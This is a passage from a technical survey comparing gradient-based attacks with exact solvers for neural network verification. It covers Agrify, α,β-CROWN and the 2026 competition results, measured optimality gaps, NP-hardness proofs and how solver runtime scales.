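An attack can also make the exact problem smaller. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for the minimum perturbation query with a tool named Agrify. Agrify first runs PGD to find an adversarial example. The smallest perturbation cannot be larger than the one PGD found, so the MIP solver only has to search within that distance of the original input. In a smaller region, more neurons are stable and need no binary variable.

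For the small network with x₀ = 2, where outputs of 1.5 or more count as bad, an attack that moves left finds x = 1.25, a change of 0.75. The solver then only has to search the interval from 1.25 to 2.75. The middle neuron is always active there, which leaves one binary variable instead of two. The solver still finds the smaller change of 0.5 to the right, so its answer is correct even though the attack missed the smallest change.

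Zhu and colleagues compared Agrify with two MIP-based verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, on the first 100 MNIST test images, with changes of up to 15/255 per pixel. The table gives the total time for each network.

| ReLUs | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500 (adversarially trained) | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

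Agrify was 3 to 35 times faster than MIPVerify. The abstract reports speedups of up to 69 times, but no speedup that large appears in the totals for runs that finished. Venus was faster than Agrify on the first three networks, but it solves an easier problem, since it looks for any adversarial example within the limit rather than the smallest one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the attack, because Agrify also computes its neuron bounds differently. It uses symbolic interval propagation, a relative of CROWN that carries linear formulas through the network. On the adversarially trained network, 94 of the 98 images had no adversarial example within the limit. PGD could have shrunk the region little, if at all, for those images, so most of the 35-fold speedup on this network probably comes from the bounds.

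### Why a threshold is easier than the maximum

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN mostly check yes-or-no properties, such as whether an output can exceed a threshold, which usually takes less work than finding the maximum. Bunel and colleagues point out that the same branch-and-bound procedure can do this check if it starts with the threshold in place of the incumbent. It can then discard any case whose upper bound is below the threshold and stop at the first input whose output is above it.

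In the small network, one pass of CROWN with α = 1 gives an upper bound of 4, which proves that f(x) ≤ 5. Proving f(x) ≤ 3.5 requires a split, because the best bound without one is 3.67. A single input such as x = 2.9 refutes f(x) ≤ 2.5, even though it does not maximize f. The hard thresholds are those just above and just below the maximum, which is 3. Finding the maximum to within a small tolerance always requires settling thresholds that close to it.

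Finding a network's maximum output and checking whether that maximum exceeds a threshold are about equally hard in the worst case. Both are NP-hard, and bisection finds the maximum with a modest number of threshold queries. They differ in practice because many thresholds people care about are far from the maximum.

When a threshold is far from a network's maximum output, a rough estimate of the maximum is enough to guess the answer to a query correctly. One set of 32 queries in the 2026 verification competition illustrates this. Each query compares a network's single output with a random number. SobolBox, a tool that samples the region and then improves the best points with methods such as L-BFGS-B, answered all 32 correctly, although it answers "holds" without proof when its search finds no violation.

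### Results from the verification competitions

Ladner and colleagues report how these methods performed in the 2026 competition. Networks in its main track had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The people who proposed each set of queries chose its time limits, which averaged about 141 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and one GPU with 24 GB of memory.

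α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties (59%) and refuted 1,182 (35%), which leaves 209 (6%) without a correct answer. Almost a third of the properties came from safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only 128 hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 91% of the rest. Since every property had a fixed threshold, these rates probably overstate how often it could find a maximum in the same time.

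SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, shows how much of this can be done without branching. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of them settles the query. Its submission ran on a machine without a GPU.

| Query set | Queries | Proved: SuperSimple | Proved: α,β-CROWN | Refuted: SuperSimple | Refuted: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware images) | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
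| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 45 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 544 | 1,982 | 1,007 | 1,182 |

Branching made by far the largest difference to proofs. However, the zero for CIFAR-100 is misleading because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that set, had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. Propagation alone would prove a larger share on an unfiltered set.

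PGD did much better at refuting properties. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, and on most of the ordinary image classifiers it missed few or none of the known ones. Two sets account for almost half of the difference. The traffic-sign networks contain sign functions, which mask the gradient, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, but a rival tool, Vibecheck, also found 39 of the hidden counterexamples. Hidden maxima like these may be rare in trained networks, but a failed PGD run is weak evidence that there are none.

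The number of parameters did not predict difficulty well. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. It left 28 of the 180 CORA queries unsettled, on networks with about a million parameters or fewer and with a limit of 30 seconds per query. It also failed on 22 of 60 queries about image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The organizer who proposed those queries had chosen them partly because α,β-CROWN had already timed out on some.

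Some of the reported proofs may be unsound. On 200 queries about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so the organizers scored all 200 of ACT's answers as correct. But the query set's proposers had removed most of the images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its score isn't enough to show that.

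α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. The rise since then doesn't measure progress, because the main track grew from 16 sets of queries to 24. In both years, the organizers found that the best tools combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with 3,108 correct answers, also uses this design. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

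## Measured gaps where the true optimum is known

Measuring how far a gradient-based optimizer falls short requires the true optimum, and for a trained network, finding it usually requires running an exact solver to completion. The direct comparisons therefore cover small networks and queries that a solver could settle. They measure three quantities: the optimality gap in the output, the share of images on which an attack fails to find a bad input that exists, and the excess distance in a minimum perturbation query.

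Even the same mistake can produce different percentage gaps. On the small network, a search that climbs to x = 1 returns an output of 2, about 33% below the maximum of 3. In the perturbation query from x₀ = 2, a search that goes left returns a change of 0.75, 50% larger than the minimum of 0.5.

### Gaps in the output

Strong and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and L-BFGS on all 360 of their output optimization queries, half on ACAS Xu and half on TinyTaxiNet. In the TinyTaxiNet queries, each of 128 pixels could differ from its value in a training image by up to 0.016, 0.04 or 0.08.

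For each query that at least one exact solver finished, they plotted the value each optimizer reached against the true maximum. L-BFGS came closest. They describe the approximate and true maxima as often similar but sometimes markedly different, with substantial gaps among the queries with the largest true maxima.

The scatter plot has no accompanying average or largest gap, so users can rank the three methods but can't tell how large a gap to expect. A single average across both networks would mean little anyway, because the ACAS Xu objective is a difference between two scores and the TinyTaxiNet objective is a distance.

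The runtimes, in seconds, are more precise.

| Optimizer | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| L-BFGS | 0.02 | 0.35 | 68.7 | 5,893 |

The implementation fault in L-BFGS made one query take more than an hour and a half. If the mean covers all 360 queries, that query accounts for almost a quarter of the total time. The median is a better guide to the method's usual runtime.

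The time an approximate answer saves depends on the query. MIPVerify solved every TinyTaxiNet query, in 17.5 seconds on average, so an engineer with one such query might as well wait for the exact answer. A gradient method saves more time on many ACAS Xu queries, where the exact run took two hours and ended without an optimum.

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) also studied output queries in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, but on networks much less suited to gradient search. In a binarized network, every weight is −1 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs the sign of its input. The network's output changes only in jumps, so FGSM needs a surrogate, which replaces sign(s) with s when s is between −1 and 1.

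The surrogate can point the wrong way. Consider

f(x) = sign(x − 0.8) − sign(x − 0.1) − sign(x − 0.2), with 0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.9.

The last two neurons never switch in this range, so f is −3 below x = 0.8 and −1 from there on. But the surrogate's three terms have slopes of 1, −1 and −1, so its total slope is −1. FGSM therefore moves left from the centre to x = 0.3 and returns −3, although moving right would have reached the maximum of −1.

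Khalil and colleagues wrote the exact problem as a mixed-integer program (MIP) that maximizes the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the predicted class. On small networks, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fell short of the MIP's optimal solutions. The solver soon became too slow as networks and input regions grew, so they developed a heuristic called IProp.

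IProp starts from the signs in the last hidden layer that would maximize the objective. It then works back to the input, solving a small MIP for each earlier layer to find signs that produce as many of the desired ones as possible. For networks with 2 to 5 hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons, each of these MIPs took a few seconds. IProp compared favorably with FGSM on images of digits and clothing, but it provides no upper bound. Its advantage may not carry over to ReLU networks, where gradient search can use the true slope.

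### Gaps that change a yes-or-no answer

A small output gap can matter a great deal when the maximum is near a threshold. Tjeng and colleagues measured this with digit classifiers by checking whether any change of up to ε per pixel makes the classifier mislabel an image. This check is an output query with a threshold of zero.

For each of the five classifiers below, MIPVerify determined for every test image whether some allowed change would make the classifier get it wrong. This took about ten hours per test set on eight processors for two of the network designs. The first three percentages are error rates. The last column, calculated from them, covers only images that the classifier gets right when unchanged but wrong after some allowed change.

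| Classifier | ε | No change | Under PGD | Worst case | Attackable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Among the images where an attack could turn a correct classification into an error, PGD missed about one in nine in the first row and more than two in five at ε = 0.4. PGD's error rate in the first row is still only 0.27 percentage points below the exact one, because most images have no adversarial example and the classifier gets some others wrong without any attack.

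The small network shows how this happens. With x₀ = 2 and outputs of 1.5 or more counted as bad, the smallest input change that produces a bad output is 0.5. If ε is 0.6, the region runs from 1.4 to 2.6, and PGD with small steps finds a bad output only when it starts above 2. A random start therefore fails half the time. If ε is 0.75 or more, bad outputs exist in both directions and almost every start succeeds.

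Tjeng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave PGD one random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest adversarial change was far below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as that change approached ε. They warn that someone could exploit this to make a network look robust to PGD, by training it so that most of its adversarial examples lie just within ε. Restarts would find some of the examples PGD missed, as they would on the small network.

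A 43% miss rate is compatible with very small output gaps. If PGD's best input leaves the right class ahead by 0.01 and the true optimum puts a wrong class ahead by 0.01, the image counts as a miss although the gap is only 0.02. The miss rate is still serious for anyone who relies on PGD's yes-or-no answer about whether an image can be misclassified.

### Gaps in the smallest perturbation

Carlini and colleagues tested an attack designed for the minimum perturbation query. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradient search to minimize

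d(x₀, x) + c·g(x),

where d is the distance from the original image and c is a positive weight. The penalty g is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target class's score, or zero once the target class is ahead.

The experiment paired each of 10 digit images with each of the 9 other digits as a target, giving 90 queries. It repeated these queries on two versions of one small network, one with ordinary training and one trained on adversarial examples, and with two distance measures: L∞, the largest change to any pixel, and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

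For each query, Reluplex started with the attack's distance as an upper limit on the smallest perturbation and 0 as a lower limit. It then bisected the interval until the limits were within 0.001 of each other. The table shows how much smaller, on average, the final perturbation was than the attack's. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Training and distance | Queries finished | Finished queries | All 90 queries | Unfinished queries |
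|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 11.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 34.9% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81 | 11.6% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 0.1% |

When Reluplex ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest adversarial perturbation it had found. If that was no better than the attack's result, they recorded an improvement of zero. The low figures for unfinished queries therefore reflect how little the solver achieved before the time limit, and the attack may have done just as badly on those queries as on the others. The column for all 90 queries understates the attack's gap for the same reason.

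The finished queries measure the gap more fairly, except in the second row, which has only six. The L1 distance was harder for Reluplex partly because it needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. In the two L∞ rows, an improvement of 11.6% means the attack's perturbation was roughly 13% too large. Some of this gap may come from the choice of attack, since its developers originally designed it for a third distance, L2.

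An attack with an average error of this size can still be good enough to compare networks. On the 35 L∞ queries that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack found distances of 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

Comparisons on single queries are less reliable. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the smallest perturbation, by 12.8% on average. This reduction is about as large as the attack's average error, so the attack alone could not have established it.

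### A pool of attacks on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, using about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three network architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training modified to make exact solving easier.

The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because the network with the most parameters had only 100 ReLUs, while a CIFAR-10 network with 18,000 parameters had 1,800 ReLUs.

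For every image and network, MIPVerify searched for the smallest L∞ perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Marro and Lombardi also ran seven attacks and kept the closest adversarial example any of them found. The table shows how much the average distance to these examples exceeded the exact one when each attack used its slower, more thorough settings.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
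| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Basic iterative method (FGSM in small steps) | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary of a linear approximation of the network. It had the smallest excess of any single attack on CIFAR-10, but its excess on MNIST was larger than PGD's. On both datasets, the pool's excess was less than half that of any single attack.

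An attack with a poor average can still be useful in a pool. Brendel–Bethge, which moves along the boundary between classes, was fourth best on MNIST, but removing it from the pool raised the excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack. It must have found the closest example on many images while doing badly on others. FGSM and random noise added almost nothing to the pool.

More computation did not reliably reduce the excess. With faster settings, the pool's excess was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher on one dataset and slightly lower on the other than with the slower settings. Brendel–Bethge's excess on CIFAR-10 fell from 509% to 51% with the faster settings, which use a larger step size, so the 509% reflects the settings more than the attack.

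The exact runs, the slower attacks and some test runs took about 45,000 core-hours in total, or roughly 1.1 per image and network. The faster pool took about 8 hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card, or about 0.7 seconds per image and network.

The pool's distances were also predictable from the exact ones. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line between the two for each network, and the average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10 (1 would be a perfect fit). A consistent overestimate does little harm because the user can correct for it.

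They also tested a cautious correction, a line chosen so that only 1% of the exact distances fall below it. On images not used for fitting, between 0.9% and 1.2% of the exact distances fell below the line on all 18 networks. With the faster pool, the share was 4.1% on one CIFAR-10 network and close to 1% on the others. The correction needs exact distances from the same network, so it is not available for a network that is too large to solve. The experiment does not show that a line fitted on one network works on another.

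Marro and Lombardi published the exact and approximate adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset. Developers of a new attack can measure its gap on these images without repeating the exact search.

Fast lower bounds on the smallest perturbation can have much larger gaps. On two small digit classifiers with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances with the best lower bound from several incomplete verifiers of the time. For L∞, the bound was less than half the true distance on average. If attacks came as close on those networks as in the comparisons above, the weak bound caused most of the certified gap. Bounds have improved since then, but a large certified gap is still poor evidence that an attack's result is far from the optimum.

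### Averages and worst cases

Errors on individual queries can be much larger than the averages above. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, compared with an average of about 12%. At 40%, the attack's perturbation was two-thirds larger than necessary. The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, so gaps this large can occur even in small networks.

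When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on the same image for other targets. For one image of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the exact L∞ perturbations were 21% to 47% better than the attack's. The 90 queries come from only 10 images, so they therefore provide less evidence than 90 independent queries would. Trying another target class is also a weak check on a result, because the attack may fail in the same way.

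For the pool of seven attacks, the excess also varied between networks, from 0.26% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% on one MNIST network. In all six designs, it was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This is a problem because researchers often use attacks to show that adversarial training has made a network robust.

The measured gap also depends on how it is averaged. In the last row of the table for Carlini and colleagues, the average distance fell by only 1.2%, from 6.44 to 6.36, but the average of the percentage improvements was 6.3%. The first figure gives more weight to queries with large distances, so the attack must have had larger relative gaps on queries with small distances, where the network is most vulnerable. Marro and Lombardi compare average distances, so the relative gaps behind their 4.09% and 2.21% could also be larger on queries with small distances.

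The pool came within 1/255 of the exact distance, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file, for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. On the MNIST network with the largest excess, it did so for only 49% of images.

The CIFAR-10 figure is less impressive than it looks because the smallest perturbations on those networks are often tiny, so even a small absolute error can be large relative to them. FGSM came within 1/255 on 69% of CIFAR-10 images even though its average distance was 32% too large.

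None of these experiments limits the worst-case gap, because the largest gap in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest possible gap. An average excess of a few percent may be fine for a user who needs a typical answer, but the average can't be used to rule out a single dangerous input.

### Queries that no solver finished

A gap is measurable only if an exact solver finishes, so the results exclude the hardest queries. In the output comparison, the exact solvers finished all 180 TinyTaxiNet queries but only between 97 and 107 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. The upper bound of 107 follows from the totals Strong and colleagues give for all their queries. At least 73 ACAS Xu queries are therefore missing from the scatter plot.

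The queries that Reluplex did not finish had larger attack distances than those it finished. For the ordinary network and L∞ distance, the attack's average distance was 0.042 on the finished queries, and the figures that Carlini and colleagues give for all 90 queries imply an average of about 0.078 on the rest. In their other three settings, distances were larger on the unfinished queries by factors of about 1.4 to 4. Their results on finished queries therefore mostly describe images close to a class boundary.

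Gradient methods plausibly do worse on the missing queries. A larger region usually contains more unstable neurons, which gives the exact solver more cases to check and allows more separate peaks. But loose bounds can also make a query slow to solve exactly even if the output has only one peak, and gradient search would then find the maximum easily.

The larger comparison is inconclusive because Marro and Lombardi excluded every result that MIPVerify could not prove optimal, which was 11.95% of the MNIST results and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 ones. For one CIFAR-10 network, MIPVerify proved only 56% of its results optimal, so the pool's excess of 1.44% on that network does not cover the other 44% of images.

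MIPVerify solved every image for all three networks of one of their CIFAR-10 designs, so no images were excluded there. The pool's excess averaged 2.5% on these networks, compared with 2.0% on the other six CIFAR-10 networks. The average can therefore be low even without exclusions. However, these three networks also had the fewest parameters, and their results don't show how large the gaps are on the images excluded elsewhere.

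Reporting a range avoids some of this bias. Tjeng and colleagues measured an error rate of 11.51% with PGD on one digit classifier. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for more images, which raised the rate to 14.36%, but it timed out on another 16.45% of images. The true error rate is therefore between 14.36% and 30.81%. Leaving out the unfinished images would have made PGD's shortfall look like about 3 percentage points, when it could be as large as 19.

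Researchers also choose networks that their solvers can handle. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for designs and training settings that balanced accuracy against MIPVerify's ability to finish. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers still got only 32% to 56% of unaltered images right, far below the state of the art. Gaps measured on such networks may differ from those on networks people use in practice.

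A larger network can be solvable if its training leaves most neurons stable. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, but on average only about 1,900 were unstable for a given image. PGD produced an error rate of 76.52%, and the true rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. Some images were classified correctly but could be misclassified after an allowed change, and PGD failed to find such a change for between 18% and 23% of them. That is similar to its record on some of the much smaller digit classifiers. But this classifier is not a typical large network, because it got 73% of images wrong before any attack.

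## How runtime grows with the network

One gradient step takes polynomial time, but exact solvers can take exponential time, and some failed on networks with only a few hundred ReLUs. Complexity theory gives good reason to believe that no exact method is fast on every network, but it is much less useful for predicting how long a solver will take on a particular trained network.

### Why no exact method is likely to be fast on every network

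Suppose we want to know whether any input in a region gives an output above some threshold. A yes answer is easy to check if we are given the on/off state of every neuron at such an input. Fixing those states makes the network linear, so one linear program can find the best input with those states. Problems whose yes answers can be checked quickly with a short hint like this make up the class NP. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

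Katz and colleagues proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi extended this to attacks on classifiers, proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing an image within a given limit can alter a ReLU classifier's answer. They assume every input has a fixed number of bits, as in an ordinary image file, but the hardness carries over to more general inputs.

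Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. A simple version of the translation gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃))),

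which is 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is true and 0 if none is. With m clauses, the sum of these terms reaches m when every clause is satisfied.

Setting every variable to 1/2 also gives a sum of m, even if the formula has no solution. To prevent this, we subtract m·(xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)) for each variable. This penalty is zero when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's maximum is then m if the formula has a solution and at most m − 1 if it has none. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. An optimizer that always found the maximum in polynomial time would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

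### Guaranteed approximations are hard too

A method that only guarantees an answer of at least, say, a tenth of the maximum would still solve 3SAT. If we subtract m − 1 from the output of the 3SAT network and apply one more ReLU, the maximum is 1 when the formula has a solution and 0 when it has none. The method would therefore return a positive value exactly when the formula has a solution.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even with one hidden layer. Guaranteeing a fixed limit on the absolute gap is no easier, because multiplying the output weights of the 3SAT network by 1,000 increases the difference between the two cases from 1 to 1,000.

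A similar limit applies to the minimum perturbation query. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest L1 perturbation, where n is the number of neurons in the network. The value of ln n is about 6.7 for 800 neurons and 9.2 for 10,000, but the theorem concerns growth with n and doesn't fix the factor at any particular size.

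Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. Each set becomes an input and each element becomes a neuron, and the output is positive only if the switched-on inputs cover every element. If all inputs start at zero, the smallest perturbation that makes the output positive corresponds to the smallest cover.

In the same paper, Weng and colleagues present lower bounds that came within a factor of two or three of Reluplex's exact distances on small networks and were more than 10,000 times faster to compute. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee for all networks but still allows good results on many of them.

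### Networks with few inputs

The 3SAT network has one input per variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy. They do have far fewer linear regions than on/off patterns. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in the input space. With n neurons and d inputs, these boundaries divide the space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

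regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. The table gives this limit for a layer of 50 ReLUs, which has 2⁵⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The last column assumes one linear program per region at a millisecond each.

| Inputs | Most possible regions | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.3 seconds |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 40 minutes |
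| 10 | 13.4 billion | 155 days |
| 50 or more | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |

With five inputs, at most about one in 475 million on/off patterns can occur. A second hidden layer of 50 neurons can split every region again, which raises the maximum number of regions to about 5.6 × 10¹².

Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the maximum by going through the regions. It works layer by layer, dividing each region along the switching boundaries of the next layer and storing the inequalities that define each region and the linear formula that holds there. It then solves one linear program per region. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the runtime is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the problem. This is polynomial if h and d are fixed, but doubling the width of a one-layer network multiplies n^(hd) by 32 with five inputs and by 1,024 with ten.

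Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the number of inputs must affect the exponent of the runtime and not just a constant factor. For networks of fixed depth, the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The hypothesis is that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The proof has to encode a hard problem in very few inputs. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The network has one input per colour, and its value, which is not limited to 0 or 1, selects a node of that colour. The node values come from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes. With four colours, the network's maximum output is 10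 if such a group exists and at most 9 otherwise.

Froese and colleagues prove that even for networks with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. This is consistent with the zigzag network from the first section, whose number of pieces quadruples with every layer.

### Why the theorems do not predict a particular runtime

All of these proofs construct special networks that encode a logic or graph problem. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge they chose theirs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. A result about typical trained networks would need assumptions about the training data and the learning algorithm, and they note that such proofs are very difficult except in special cases. They still expect their theorems to matter in practice, because networks can learn functions as complex as Boolean formulas.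 But a network trained on photographs may not represent a hard formula, even if networks can represent one in principle.

The theorems also describe how runtime grows as networks get larger, so they don't limit the runtime for a single network of fixed size. Counts of regions or patterns don't limit it either, because branch and bound can discard a huge number of patterns with one upper bound.

### What drives runtime in practice

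Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, measured how long Gurobi took to find a network's exact minimum. The networks approximate the same three two-input functions that Plate and colleagues used and have 25 neurons in each hidden layer. The table shows average times for networks with ordinary training. Nearly all neurons in these networks were unstable.

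| Hidden layers | Neurons | Himmelblau | Peaks | Ackley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4.1 s | 2.4 s | 3.8 s |
| 3 | 75 | 244 s | 117 s | 463 s |
| 5 | 125 | over 1,800 s | over 1,800 s | over 1,800 s |

Adding a third layer made the networks take 50 to 120 times longer to solve. That is a factor of about 1.2 per added neuron, well below the worst-case factor of 2, but runtime would still grow exponentially if this rate continued. At the same rate, the five-layer Himmelblau network would take about ten days, though this is an extrapolation because Gurobi stopped after 30 minutes.

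Extra layers add unstable neurons and loosen the bounds. On the Himmelblau networks, the gap between the linear relaxation and the true minimum rose from 24 with two layers to 351 with five. Tsay also trained networks on a five-input version of Ackley's function, and their results help separate the effect of depth from that of the number of neurons. Networks with three layers of 50 neurons had an average gap of 33, while those with five layers of 25 had a gap of 377 despite having fewer neurons in total. The average solve times were close, at 1,364 and 1,541 seconds, but the 1,800-second limit probably hides part of the difference.

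The number of inputs affected runtime less here than the region counts might suggest. With five layers of 25 neurons, the five-input Ackley networks were no slower to solve than the two-input ones. Gurobi branches on neurons, so extra inputs don't directly add cases to its search. The number of inputs matters much more for methods that split the input region or list the network's linear regions.

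Unstable neurons and loose bounds each slow the search. Tsay varied them partly independently by adding penalties to the training error. These are the results for Himmelblau networks with five layers:

| Penalty during training | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Cases searched | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 351 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 s |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.01 | 693,000 | 582 s |
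| Bound width | 79 | 0.24 | 1,280 | 1.7 s |
| Both | 77 | 0.00 | 204 | 0.6 s |

When every neuron was unstable, the search took nearly ten minutes even with almost no relaxation gap. Making about a third of the neurons stable reduced the time to under two seconds, although the gap was larger. For these networks at least, the number of unstable neurons seems to have slowed the search more than the relaxation gap did.

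Shrinking the input region affects both factors because it tightens the neuron bounds. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the small network has no unstable neurons and needs no search. Optimizing the same network can therefore take far longer over the full range of possible inputs than over a small box around one image.

### How much extra time helps

In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on seven image classifiers with three time limits per image. The table shows the share of images left undecided, meaning α,β-CROWN did not prove them robust and attacks found no adversarial example. "5 × 100" means five layers of 100 neurons.

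| Classifier | ReLUs | Change per pixel | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 800 | 0.026 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 2/255 | 28% | 22% | 20% |
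| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first six networks, raising the limit from 10 to 30 seconds reduced the undecided share by 3.2 percentage points on average. Raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share by only another 1.7 points. Each extra second reduced the share by about 0.16 points in the first increase and by less than 0.001 points in the second. The second increase also added almost 15 minutes to the average time per image.

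Liao and colleagues explain that the number of cases a solver can examine grows in proportion to time, but the number it must examine can grow exponentially with the number of neurons it has to split. If every split doubles the number of cases, 67 times as much time allows only about six more levels of splitting. The small gain suggests that most of the undecided images needed many more than six additional levels.

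The number of ReLUs predicts difficulty very poorly in this table. The ResNet has over 200 times as many ReLUs as the smallest network, but α,β-CROWN needed only two seconds per image and left none undecided. The ResNet's developers trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 29% of images correctly. Liao and colleagues chose the other six networks because they are hard to verify, so the shares of undecided images are much higher than in the 2026 verification competition.

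Other exact methods also performed poorly on the smallest network, even with 10,000 seconds per image. The verifier NNenum proved 49% of images robust, a full MIP 40% and Marabou 28%. α,β-CROWN had proved 40% robust with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 90% of the images could be robust.

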